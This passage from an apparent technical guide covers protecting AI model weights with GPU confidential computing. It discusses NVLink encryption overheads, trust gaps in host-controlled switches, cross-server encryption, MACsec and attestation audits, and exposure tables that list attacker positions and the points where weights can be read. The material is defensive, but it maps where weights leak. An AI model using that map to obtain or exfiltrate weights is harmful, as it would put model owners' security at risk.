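These tests are good evidence that partitions work in normal use, but Yin and Wang didn't try to break through the boundary between tenants. They also didn't run GPU programs on four-GPU partitions, and a bug in the host's software stopped them from testing all eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid did run models on eight GPUs in a single-tenant B200 server.

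The software may not support everything the hardware can do. NVIDIA's design for confidential containers on Kubernetes requires the operator to assign all of a host's GPUs to one virtual machine. Anyone planning to share a server between tenants should check that their software allows it.

### The host still programs the NVLink switches

A privileged program called Fabric Manager sets up the partitions and programs the switches. On Hopper, the virtual machine receives the switches together with the GPUs, so the tenant can run this program. On Blackwell, it runs on the host, and Targon, a GPU provider, gives instructions for installing it there.

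Yin and Wang point out that a Blackwell tenant can't check which version of Fabric Manager the host runs, how the host has configured it, or what the switches' routing tables contain. These tables determine where the tenant's NVLink traffic goes. The tenant can check the attestation of its virtual machine and GPUs, and whether its NVLink connections are healthy.

If NVLink encryption works as NVIDIA describes, a hostile host could still use this control to:

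- stop or slow a job by shutting down connections or dropping packets;
- send a tenant's packets to another tenant's GPU, which would receive only ciphertext;
- count and time packets to estimate prompt lengths or work out how the tenant has split the model.

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPUs use AES-GCM on every path in and out, so the host shouldn't be able to read the packets or alter them without detection.

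This protection depends on which GPUs receive the keys. If the host adds a GPU that it controls to a tenant's partition, that GPU can't decrypt anything as long as the tenant's GPUs share keys only with GPUs that the virtual machine has attested. If they accept any GPU that Fabric Manager lists, the host might obtain a key. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain how the driver and a GPU agree on keys, but not how GPUs agree on keys with one another. There is no evidence that this attack works, but a customer with valuable weights should ask NVIDIA how the design prevents it.

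Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in its own attested virtual machine and signing the routing tables. Until that is done, a tenant can rent the whole server, which removes the neighbouring tenants who might receive misrouted traffic but leaves the host in control of the switches.

NVIDIA's newer Confidential Bare Metal may solve the problem differently. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that NVIDIA launched it on 21 October for developers of frontier models who use other companies' servers, giving them a dedicated machine instead of a virtual one. According to NVIDIA, the model's owner operates and verifies the system, and the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. The gap closes if the owner also runs Fabric Manager, which buyers would need to confirm. The provider's technicians would still have physical access to the server.

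### What NVLink encryption costs

Asad and Grunseid measured how encryption affects data transfers on four B200s. It reduced bandwidth by 11–12% when the copy engines moved the data and by about 18% when ordinary GPU programs did. It also increased the delay for a small write to another GPU from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. This added delay particularly affects mixture-of-experts models, which send many small pieces of data to experts on different GPUs.

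The paper's figures for collective operations, in which all the GPUs exchange data, don't add up:

| Operation | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Loss stated in the paper | Loss recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 10% | 15.7% |
| All-to-all, in which every GPU sends different data to every other | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 10% | 12.8% |

Asad and Grunseid attribute the 10% to overlapping transfers, which hide some of the delay. But if the bandwidths are right, both operations lost more than plain copy-engine transfers did. The bandwidths could be misprints, so planning for a 16% loss in all-reduce is safer.

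A job that spends most of its time calculating loses much less than this. For example, if a job spends 20% of its time waiting for all-reduce, and all-reduce runs at 84.3% of its normal speed, the waiting takes 18.6% longer and the whole job takes 3.7% longer.

In serving tests, Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, using 1,024-token prompts, 2,048-token answers and 32 simultaneous requests. On eight GPUs, encryption reduced throughput by 3.6% in one set of five repeated runs and 2.8% in another. On four GPUs, it reduced throughput by 1.5%. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so for this model, using fewer GPUs saves far more money than encryption costs.

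The loss is larger for short answers. With 256-token answers, it was 14.4% on eight GPUs. The GPUs process a whole prompt at once, which produces large all-reduces, but each later token adds only a small one, so a long answer spreads the prompt's overhead over more tokens. The exact percentages are uncertain, because single runs with 2,048-token answers at the same settings gave losses of 1.1% and 4.8%.

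Training loses more because the GPUs exchange large arrays throughout each step:

| Model, on eight B200s | Step in normal mode | Step in confidential mode | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit (bf16) | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit (FP8) | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, 43 billion weights | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The paper's main figure for training overhead, 10–13%, excludes the 8-bit result. On this system, 8-bit training was slower than 16-bit training in both modes, so there was no reason to use it. Developers whose software runs faster with 8-bit numbers would need to measure the overhead themselves, because faster calculation makes communication a larger share of each step.

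### Vera Rubin extends the promise to a whole rack

Blackwell's multi-GPU mode covers at most eight GPUs. Eight B300s have 2.3 terabytes of HBM, enough to train about 144 billion weights at 16 bytes each, not counting activations. A protected group of 72 GPUs with the same memory per GPU could hold nine times as much, or about 1.3 trillion weights. Many more models could then train without sending anything over the cluster network.

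NVIDIA has announced a single security domain for the Vera Rubin NVL72, covering its 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the connections between them. NVIDIA says the system performs nearly as well as an unencrypted one. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* adds that the rack encrypts data on its high-speed connections. In CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, NVIDIA says the Vera CPU's confidential-computing feature makes it possible to protect the whole rack.

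NVIDIA says manufacturers are building Vera Rubin systems at scale and shipping them. Patrizio (2026) reported on 1 October in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* that the cloud provider CoreWeave was offering the racks. However, customers who rent a rack may not be able to turn on confidential mode across all 72 of its GPUs.

The performance claim also needs testing on Rubin, because NVIDIA's 98% figure and the other companies' tests come from Hopper and Blackwell systems. VentureBeat lists 3.6 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth for each Rubin GPU, twice Blackwell's, so the encryption hardware must handle twice as much data per second to keep the percentage loss the same.

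Before paying for rack-scale protection, a buyer should ask for a demonstration with all 72 GPUs in one protected group and compare its speed with that of normal mode. The buyer should also ask who controls the NVLink switches and whether attestation covers their routing tables. With more GPUs and switches in the group, a gap like the one on B300 would affect much more traffic.

### Between servers, the customer must add encryption

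Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, so on the B200 system that Asad and Grunseid tested, data for another server has to go from the GPU to the CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to its GPU:

| Place | Can the host or network read the data? | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Sending GPU's memory | No, the GPU's firewall blocks them | A copy engine encrypts the data as it leaves |
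| Bounce buffer in the sending server | No | Holds ciphertext |
| Sending virtual machine's private memory | No, the CPU encrypts this memory | NVIDIA's software decrypts the data, then the customer's software must encrypt it for the network |
| Shared network buffers, network cards, cables and switches | Yes, unless the customer's software has encrypted it | Carry whatever the virtual machine sends |
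| Receiving virtual machine's private memory | No, the CPU encrypts this memory | The customer's software decrypts the data, then NVIDIA's software encrypts it for the GPU |
| Bounce buffer in the receiving server | No | Holds ciphertext |
| Receiving GPU's memory | No, the GPU's firewall blocks them | A copy engine decrypts the data as it arrives |

The fourth row is easy to overlook. NCCL, the NVIDIA library that most training software uses to exchange data between GPUs, doesn't encrypt its network traffic, so a customer who has turned on every confidential feature may still be sending plaintext gradients.

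The virtual machine has to encrypt data before placing it in the shared buffers, for example with IPsec in its operating system or TLS (the protocol that protects websites) in the application. If only the network card encrypts the data, the host can read it in those buffers first.

This route uses a lot of CPU time. Each byte is encrypted three times and decrypted three times. The two GPUs each do one of these six operations, and the CPUs do the other four. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, one CPU core could encrypt 13.9 gigabytes per second. At that rate, a server would need about 29 cores to run one 800-gigabit card at full speed in both directions. Eight cards would need about 230 cores, more than the 172 in Phala's B300 server.

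The bounce buffers would limit the speed before the network card did. An 800-gigabit card can carry 100 gigabytes per second each way. Yin and Wang copied data from a B300 at 12 gigabytes per second with one CUDA context and at 40 with several processes.

Poorly adapted software can be even slower. When Yin and Wang turned off NVLink inside a server, NCCL fell back to ordinary network software and transferred only about 10 megabytes per second. Encryption can't be the cause, because the bounce buffers are about a thousand times faster. At that speed, a GPU running the example model would need at least a quarter of a second to send its 2.6 megabytes of activations for each token.

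### Training across several servers

Suppose the example model trains on 64 GPUs in eight servers. If the developer shards it across all of them, 414 gigabytes enter each server at every step. If each server holds a complete sharded copy, only gradients cross the network. A ring all-reduce between the eight servers then brings in

2 × 7/8 × 140 gigabytes = 245 gigabytes.

The table estimates how long these transfers would take, using Phala's B300 speeds for copying data to the GPU:

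| Method | Normal mode, 800 GB/s per server | Confidential mode, one CUDA context per GPU, 90 GB/s | Confidential mode, several processes per GPU, 273 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard across all 64 GPUs | 0.5 s | 4.6 s | 1.5 s |
| Shard within each server | 0.3 s | 2.7 s | 0.9 s |

These estimates are best cases because they assume that all eight GPUs can copy at full speed together and that encrypting the network traffic adds no delay. Asad and Grunseid tested training only within one server, and Yin and Wang left RDMA between servers for later work, so neither group's results can confirm the estimates.

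A few extra seconds per step matter little if each step takes a minute, but they would more than double a two-second step. Developers can reduce the slowdown by sharding within each server and by processing several batches before exchanging gradients. In-network reduction can't help unless developers mask the gradients.

Confidential training across servers also needs a way to decide which machines may join. If every server checked every other, a job with 512 servers would need 130,816 mutual checks. It is simpler for one key service to attest each server and then give it the job's network key. But when the model is sharded across servers, each server receives the whole model at every step, so an attacker who gets one fake server past attestation gets all the weights.

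### Serving with separate prefill and decode machines

A language model answers in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt and creates the KV cache. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. Some services run the two stages on separate machines so that long prompts don't hold up other users' answers. The KV cache must then cross the network for every request, usually by RDMA.

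For the 4,112-token medical prompt, the example model's cache is 1.35 gigabytes. An 800-gigabit card could send it directly from one GPU to another in about 13 milliseconds. In confidential mode, with one CUDA context at each end, copying it out of one B300 and into another would take about 230 milliseconds, plus the time for network encryption. For a 32,000-token prompt, the two copies would take about 1.8 seconds. Software could hide part of this delay by sending each layer's cache while the GPU computes the next layer.

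Asad and Grunseid consider this arrangement harder to run in confidential mode but didn't measure it. The customer also has to make sure that the serving software encrypts the cache before sending it.

Running prefill and decode on separate GPUs inside one confidential virtual machine is better where possible. The customer wouldn't need to add any encryption, and at the 510 gigabytes per second that Yin and Wang measured over encrypted NVLink, the medical prompt's cache would move in under 3 milliseconds.

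### Direct encrypted transfers are still to come

Once both the GPU and the network card support TDISP, GPUDirect RDMA could return, and data would go straight from the GPU to the card over an encrypted PCIe connection.

The network card would still decrypt the PCIe traffic, so the customer would have to trust the card's firmware and check its attestation report. The card would also need to encrypt the data again, end to end, before sending it to the other server. Otherwise, the weights would cross the network in plaintext.

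Alternatively, the sending GPU could encrypt data for the receiving GPU, so that everything in between carries only ciphertext. Customers can't easily add this, because the copy engines that take data out of protected memory use keys shared with the local virtual machine. NVIDIA would have to let GPUs in different servers share keys and keep their message counts synchronized.

### What other companies offer

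AMD's SEV-SNP and Trusted I/O protect the CPU side, and many confidential servers combine AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs. A customer considering AMD's own GPUs needs to know whether they block the host from accessing their memory, encrypt traffic between GPUs and produce attestation reports. AMD also backs UALink and Ultra Ethernet, but encrypting those connections wouldn't stop a hostile host from reading GPU memory.

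Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs, so the limits of NVIDIA's modes apply there too. Amazon instead uses its Nitro system, which moves networking and storage into separate hardware and gives Amazon's staff no way to log in to customers' servers. This can stop an administrator from snooping, but customers have to trust Amazon's design of the whole system.

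Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute have a different goal, which is to keep users' requests private from the company that runs the model. Apple built its service on its own chips and, according to NVIDIA, is now expanding it with NVIDIA GPUs. Google runs its Gemini models on its own TPUs. An AI developer can learn from these designs but can't rent them to protect its own weights.

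## Checking that the protection is in force

A cluster whose encryption has failed often keeps working normally, and may even run faster. Operators therefore need tests that would reveal a failure, as well as a list of enabled features. The checks below run from the cables inwards to the GPUs, then cover the switch settings that let someone copy traffic.

### MACsec settings and counters

A MACsec port needs a rule for when it can't agree on keys with its neighbour. According to Cisco, "must-secure" requires encryption, while "should-secure" lets unencrypted traffic through if the key agreement fails or times out. Cisco's *MACsec Parameters Policy* lists should-secure as the default, as do Fujitsu's *MetroCluster Manuals*, which explain how to set up Cisco switches for storage systems. Defaults differ between manufacturers, and Nokia's *MACsec* describes switches that drop all traffic when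 MACsec goes down rather than send it in plaintext.

The permissive setting exists to make MACsec easier to introduce. Seaman's *MACsec Counters* explains that administrators can first count the frames that strict rules would discard, then fix the causes and turn the strict rules on. The port stays permissive until someone takes that last step.

The auditor should also check the confidentiality offset, which leaves the first 30 or 50 bytes of each frame readable so that other equipment can balance traffic. An offset of 30 exposes the headers of an ordinary IPv4 packet. An offset of 50 could also expose up to eight bytes of model data in each IPv4 RoCE packet, about 0.2% of a 4-kilobyte packet. An example in ADMIN Magazine's *Link Encryption with MACsec* uses an offset of 0 for a link to an end device but 30 between two switches, so the auditor should check each link separately.

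The port's counters record what it has actually done:

| Counter | Frames it counts | What the auditor should see |
|---|---|---|
| OutPktsEncrypted | Sent encrypted | Rises with the traffic |
| OutPktsProtected | Sent with an authentication tag but in plaintext | Zero |
| OutPktsUntagged | Sent without MACsec | Zero |
| InPktsUntagged | Received without MACsec and accepted | Zero |
| InPktsNoTag | Received without MACsec and discarded | Rises when the auditor sends a test frame |
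| InPktsNotValid | Discarded because they failed verification | Close to zero |

In OutPktsProtected, "protected" means only that changes to a frame can be detected. The frame may still be readable. The two counters for untagged frames are also easy to confuse. Intel defines InPktsNoTag as counting discarded frames, but Seaman's table appears to swap the conditions for the two counters. The auditor can check by sending one untagged frame and seeing which counter rises.

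A second test is to give one end of a spare link the wrong key. The link should stop carrying traffic or switch to a fallback key, which Nokia's switches do after about 20 seconds. Arista's *macsec* describes software that reports whether each port's traffic is protected, unprotected or blocked, and whether the port is using its main or fallback key. A monitoring program can receive an alert whenever this status changes.

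If these tests succeed, the cables are encrypted, but the switches may still hold plaintext.

### Sending a marked pattern through the cluster

To test the whole route, an auditor can send recognisable data through it and search for that data in places where it shouldn't be readable. A random 16-byte pattern is long enough. The chance of finding it by accident somewhere in a 140-gigabyte recording is about

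140 billion ÷ 2¹²⁸ ≈ 4 × 10⁻²⁸.

The test has four steps:

1. Turn encryption off on two isolated servers, send the pattern and confirm that the search finds it. Without this step, an empty result might only mean that the search doesn't work.
2. Turn encryption back on. Load a dummy model that contains the pattern many times, and send an array filled with it from GPU to GPU.
3. Record the traffic at a cable and at mirror ports on leaf and spine switches, and copy the server's memory from the host.
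4. Search the recordings, then delete them.

An all-reduce adds the GPUs' arrays together, so if eight GPUs all send the pattern, the later messages contain sums in which it no longer appears. One GPU should send the pattern while the others send zeros. The pattern also has to consist of ordinary numbers in the GPUs' number format, and the software must not compress them on the way.

The test traffic should use the same protocol as the real traffic, because a network card may encrypt ordinary packets but not RoCE packets.

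The auditor needs an optical splitter to test encryption on the cable, because a mirror port copies packets after the switch has decrypted them. Cisco's *Configuring MACSec* presents this decryption as an advantage of hop-by-hop encryption, since the network can still inspect and monitor traffic. The mirror port is the right place to test end-to-end encryption, which should leave the pattern unreadable there.

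Finding the test pattern in recorded traffic proves that the data is exposed, but a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence because it covers only the routes that the auditor recorded. Switches spread traffic over many cables, so the auditor should check the byte counters to confirm that the test data crossed every link under test. The auditor also can't tell from the search whether someone has stolen the keys.

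### Attestation that the host can't fake

An administrator can quickly check confidential mode by running `nvidia-smi conf-compute -f` inside the virtual machine. Google Cloud tells customers to expect the output "CC status: ON". A reply in *Broken GPU state query failure in AMD + H100*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, warns against checking from the host, because confidential computing treats the host as untrustworthy.

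The status line helps find mistakes but is weak evidence against an attacker, who could change the software that prints it. A verification service outside the host's control provides better evidence. It should send the GPU a fresh random number and require that number in the signed report, so the host can't submit an old report. It should also compare the GPU's identity with the operator's purchase records, which could expose a report borrowed from another computer's GPU, as in the TEE.fail attack.

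The auditor should then read the start-up scripts, because a script could mark a GPU as ready without running the attestation first. NVIDIA notes that its attestation tool doesn't set this mark, so the customer's own software has to, and Google Cloud tells customers to set it after every reboot.

Developer-tools mode is a particular risk because a GPU in this mode still encrypts its traffic and starts with the ready mark set, so it looks almost normal. According to another forum thread, *Is "CC mode = on" available?*, profilers need this mode, so an engineer might turn it on to investigate a slowdown and forget to switch back.

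Attestation is the most reliable test because it fails in developer-tools mode. Running a profiler is a useful second test. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's Nsight Systems still starts in full confidential mode but stops tracing GPU programs. If that tracing works, the GPU either is in developer-tools mode or has no protection at all.

An auditor should also confirm that the system refuses to run when something is wrong. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* has a field for positive and negative tests, but its example entries are all positive: the virtual machine boots, attestation succeeds, the key service releases a test key and the model answers requests. A key service that released keys to everyone would pass all four. The auditor should therefore request a test key twice, once with one GPU in developer-tools mode and once from a virtual machine with an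 altered disk image, and check that the service refuses both requests.

Even a correct refusal doesn't rule out forged CPU attestation, which TEE.fail and DDRop made possible.

### NVLink, multicast and switch settings

On Blackwell, the driver inside the virtual machine reports whether the GPUs are in NVLink-encryption mode, as Yin and Wang saw on their B300. The auditor can check this report by measuring the delay for a small write between GPUs, which encryption roughly quadrupled in Asad and Grunseid's tests. If the delay is no longer than in normal mode, the auditor has reason to investigate. A long delay doesn't prove that encryption is on, because faults can also slow the connection. Neither check covers the Fabric Manager settings that a Blackwell tenant can't see.

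Another quick test is to try to create a multicast object, which in confidential mode should fail with the "not supported" error listed in NVIDIA's operations guide. If the call succeeds, the GPUs are probably not in the mode the operator intended. In an InfiniBand cluster, the auditor should also turn on SHARP's statistics during a test job to see whether the switches are still adding up the job's data.

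The auditor should list the mirroring sessions, packet captures and debugging logins on every switch and compare them with the approved settings. An intruder may have altered what the switch displays, so the auditor should also look for ports that send more data than their attached devices should receive. The best test of the alarms is to start a harmless mirroring session without warning the monitoring team and time how long they take to notice.

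### Common failures and their signs

| Failure | Signs | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A link has fallen back to plaintext | The port reports unprotected traffic or OutPktsUntagged rises, while speed stays normal | Require encryption on both ports and find out why the keys failed |
| One server in a shared pool lacks confidential mode | Its attestation record is missing, or it loads weights unusually fast | Remove it from the pool and replace any keys it received |
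| A GPU is in developer-tools mode | Attestation fails, but the GPU is ready as soon as it starts and profilers work | Change the mode and reset the GPU |
| Software has taken a slow path | GPUs exchange data at about 10 megabytes per second, and NCCL's log lists network sockets | Check whether NVLink is off and whether the switches' partition settings are out of date |
| The operator attested the GPUs only once | The verification service has fewer reports than there have been restarts | Require a new report before every key release |

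An administrator may also have left MACsec off some links on purpose. Cisco (2023) listed priority flow control, which RoCE networks often use to stop busy switches from dropping packets, as unsupported with MACsec on its Nexus 9000 switches. An administrator might therefore have exempted the links that carry GPU traffic. Newer switches may not have this limit.

A server can also contain both confidential and ordinary GPUs. NVIDIA's release notes give a special driver setting for servers in which any virtual machine has a single GPU with confidential mode off. A scheduler that checks only the server's model number could send confidential work to an ordinary GPU. Unexpectedly fast copying may reveal the mistake, because confidential mode makes copying data to a GPU much slower.

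The slow path that Yin and Wang saw with NVLink off is the easiest failure to notice. To test GPUs one at a time, they started the virtual machine with a driver option that disables NVLink. If an operator copied that option into the standard disk image, every multi-GPU server would use the same slow path. They also saw address-mapping errors inside the virtual machine when Fabric Manager had outdated partition settings.

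A slowdown can have causes unrelated to security. Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16% performance loss on a job whose true loss was 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in an abnormal state. The GPU showed 100% utilisation despite running slowly, and a reboot fixed it. Turning off confidential mode to fix the slowdown would have removed the protection unnecessarily.

One-time attestation is most dangerous when a server restarts. A GPU must reset before its mode can change, and the reset wipes its memory, so an attacker can't turn off protection while keeping the model in memory. But if the start-up software has saved the decryption key, it will reload the weights without checking the GPU's new mode. Regular attestation while the model is running is still worthwhile because it can catch firmware that NVIDIA has stopped approving since the last check.

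### A worked audit of 32 servers

Suppose a company rents 32 B300 servers, each with eight GPUs, to serve the 70-billion-weight example model. Every server holds a full copy, which it loads from storage over Ethernet. The servers also send KV caches to one another. All the links are supposed to use MACsec.

The cluster has 256 GPUs and 256 cables from servers to leaf switches. If as many cables connect the leaf and spine switches, the auditor has 512 cables and 1,024 ports to check, so a program should collect the settings and counters. Attestation should produce 256 different GPU identities, each listed in the purchase records.

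Checking only a sample of the servers would be a mistake. If one of the 32 lacks confidential mode, an auditor who tests four at random has an 87.5% chance of missing it. That server holds all of the weights, even though it handles only about 3% of user requests.

The table compares three designs. "Metadata only" means the attacker can see addresses, sizes or timing. In the third design, the weight file stays encrypted until it reaches an attested virtual machine, which encrypts all its network traffic. An asterisk marks a disputed rating.

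| Exposure point | Attacker position | MACsec only | End-to-end network encryption, no confidential mode | Confidential mode and end-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network cable | Cable tap | Metadata only | Metadata only | Metadata only |
| Switch buffer or mirror port | Intruder on the switch | Readable | Metadata only | Metadata only |
| Storage server's memory | Root on that server | Readable | Readable | Metadata only |
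| GPU server's network card and host memory | Host root or management controller | Readable | Readable | Metadata only* |
| PCIe bus | Technician with an interposer | Readable | Readable | Metadata only |
| Memory bus of the GPU server | Technician with an interposer | Readable | Readable | Readable* |
| NVLink wiring | Technician with a tap on the circuit board | Readable* | Readable* | Metadata only* |
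| GPU memory | Host root | Readable | Readable | Not readable by known means |
| GPU memory | Later tenant of the same GPU | Readable* | Readable* | Not readable by known means |
| Inside the GPU package | Chip laboratory | Readable* | Readable* | Readable* |

The reasons for the disputed ratings are:

- **Host memory, against host root.** Researchers have broken AMD's SEV-SNP with software alone. The rating assumes that the operator has installed the fixes and doesn't use Milan processors.
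- **Memory bus.** DDRop copied a TDX virtual machine's memory in plaintext. Intel's cryptographic integrity mode blocks that attack, but an attacker could still forge attestation and ask the key service for the weights.
- **NVLink.** No published attack has recorded weights from NVLink, so "readable" means that no encryption stands in the way. The rating for the third design relies on NVIDIA's statement that the B300 encrypts NVLink between up to eight GPUs. Researchers have measured its speed but haven't published an attempt to break it.
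- **Later tenant.** This depends on whether the provider clears GPU memory between customers. The auditor should assume that it doesn't until the provider demonstrates otherwise.
- **GPU package.** Nobody has publicly recorded a model from running HBM in this way, but the data there is probably in plaintext.

Adding end-to-end encryption to the MACsec-only design improves only one of the ten rows. It is still a good first step, because an intruder may need only a stolen password to get into a switch and could then copy the traffic of several servers. However, only the third design keeps the weights from the provider's administrators, so a company that doesn't trust its provider needs that design.

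### Recording an exposure that the company accepts

The company can't close every exposure, and some may take months to close. For each one the company accepts, the auditor should record who made the decision and what would lead the company to reconsider it. NVIDIA's template is a reasonable start because it lists each layer's settings beside the evidence or the team responsible. For accepted exposures, the auditor should add the position an attacker would need and the compensating measures.

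Two records for this cluster might look like this:

| | Switch buffers, until end-to-end encryption is ready | Memory bus in the third design |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker could read | Weights during loading, and KV caches | Weights in the virtual machine's memory |
| Attacker position | Administrator or intruder on a switch | Technician with an interposer |
| Owner | Head of networking | Head of physical security |
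| Compensating measures | Logins from two dedicated machines only, a second person's approval for every change, and mirroring alerts sent to a separate team | Locked racks, numbered tamper-evident seals, two people at every repair, and Intel's cryptographic integrity mode |
| Evidence | Monthly test of the mirroring alert | Photographs of the seals before and after each visit |
| What reopens the decision | The planned installation date, an unexplained mirroring session or a serious flaw in the switch software | A broken seal, an unescorted visit, a move to another building or a new attack that doesn't require opening the server |

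The owner should be a named person with the authority and budget to fix the problem. Because the servers are rented, the provider has to agree to the physical measures in the contract and let the company inspect the racks. If the provider refuses, the company can't count locks and seals as compensating measures.

Every record should also have an expiry date, since a reopening event helps only if someone notices it. On that date, the owner has to accept the exposure again or close it.
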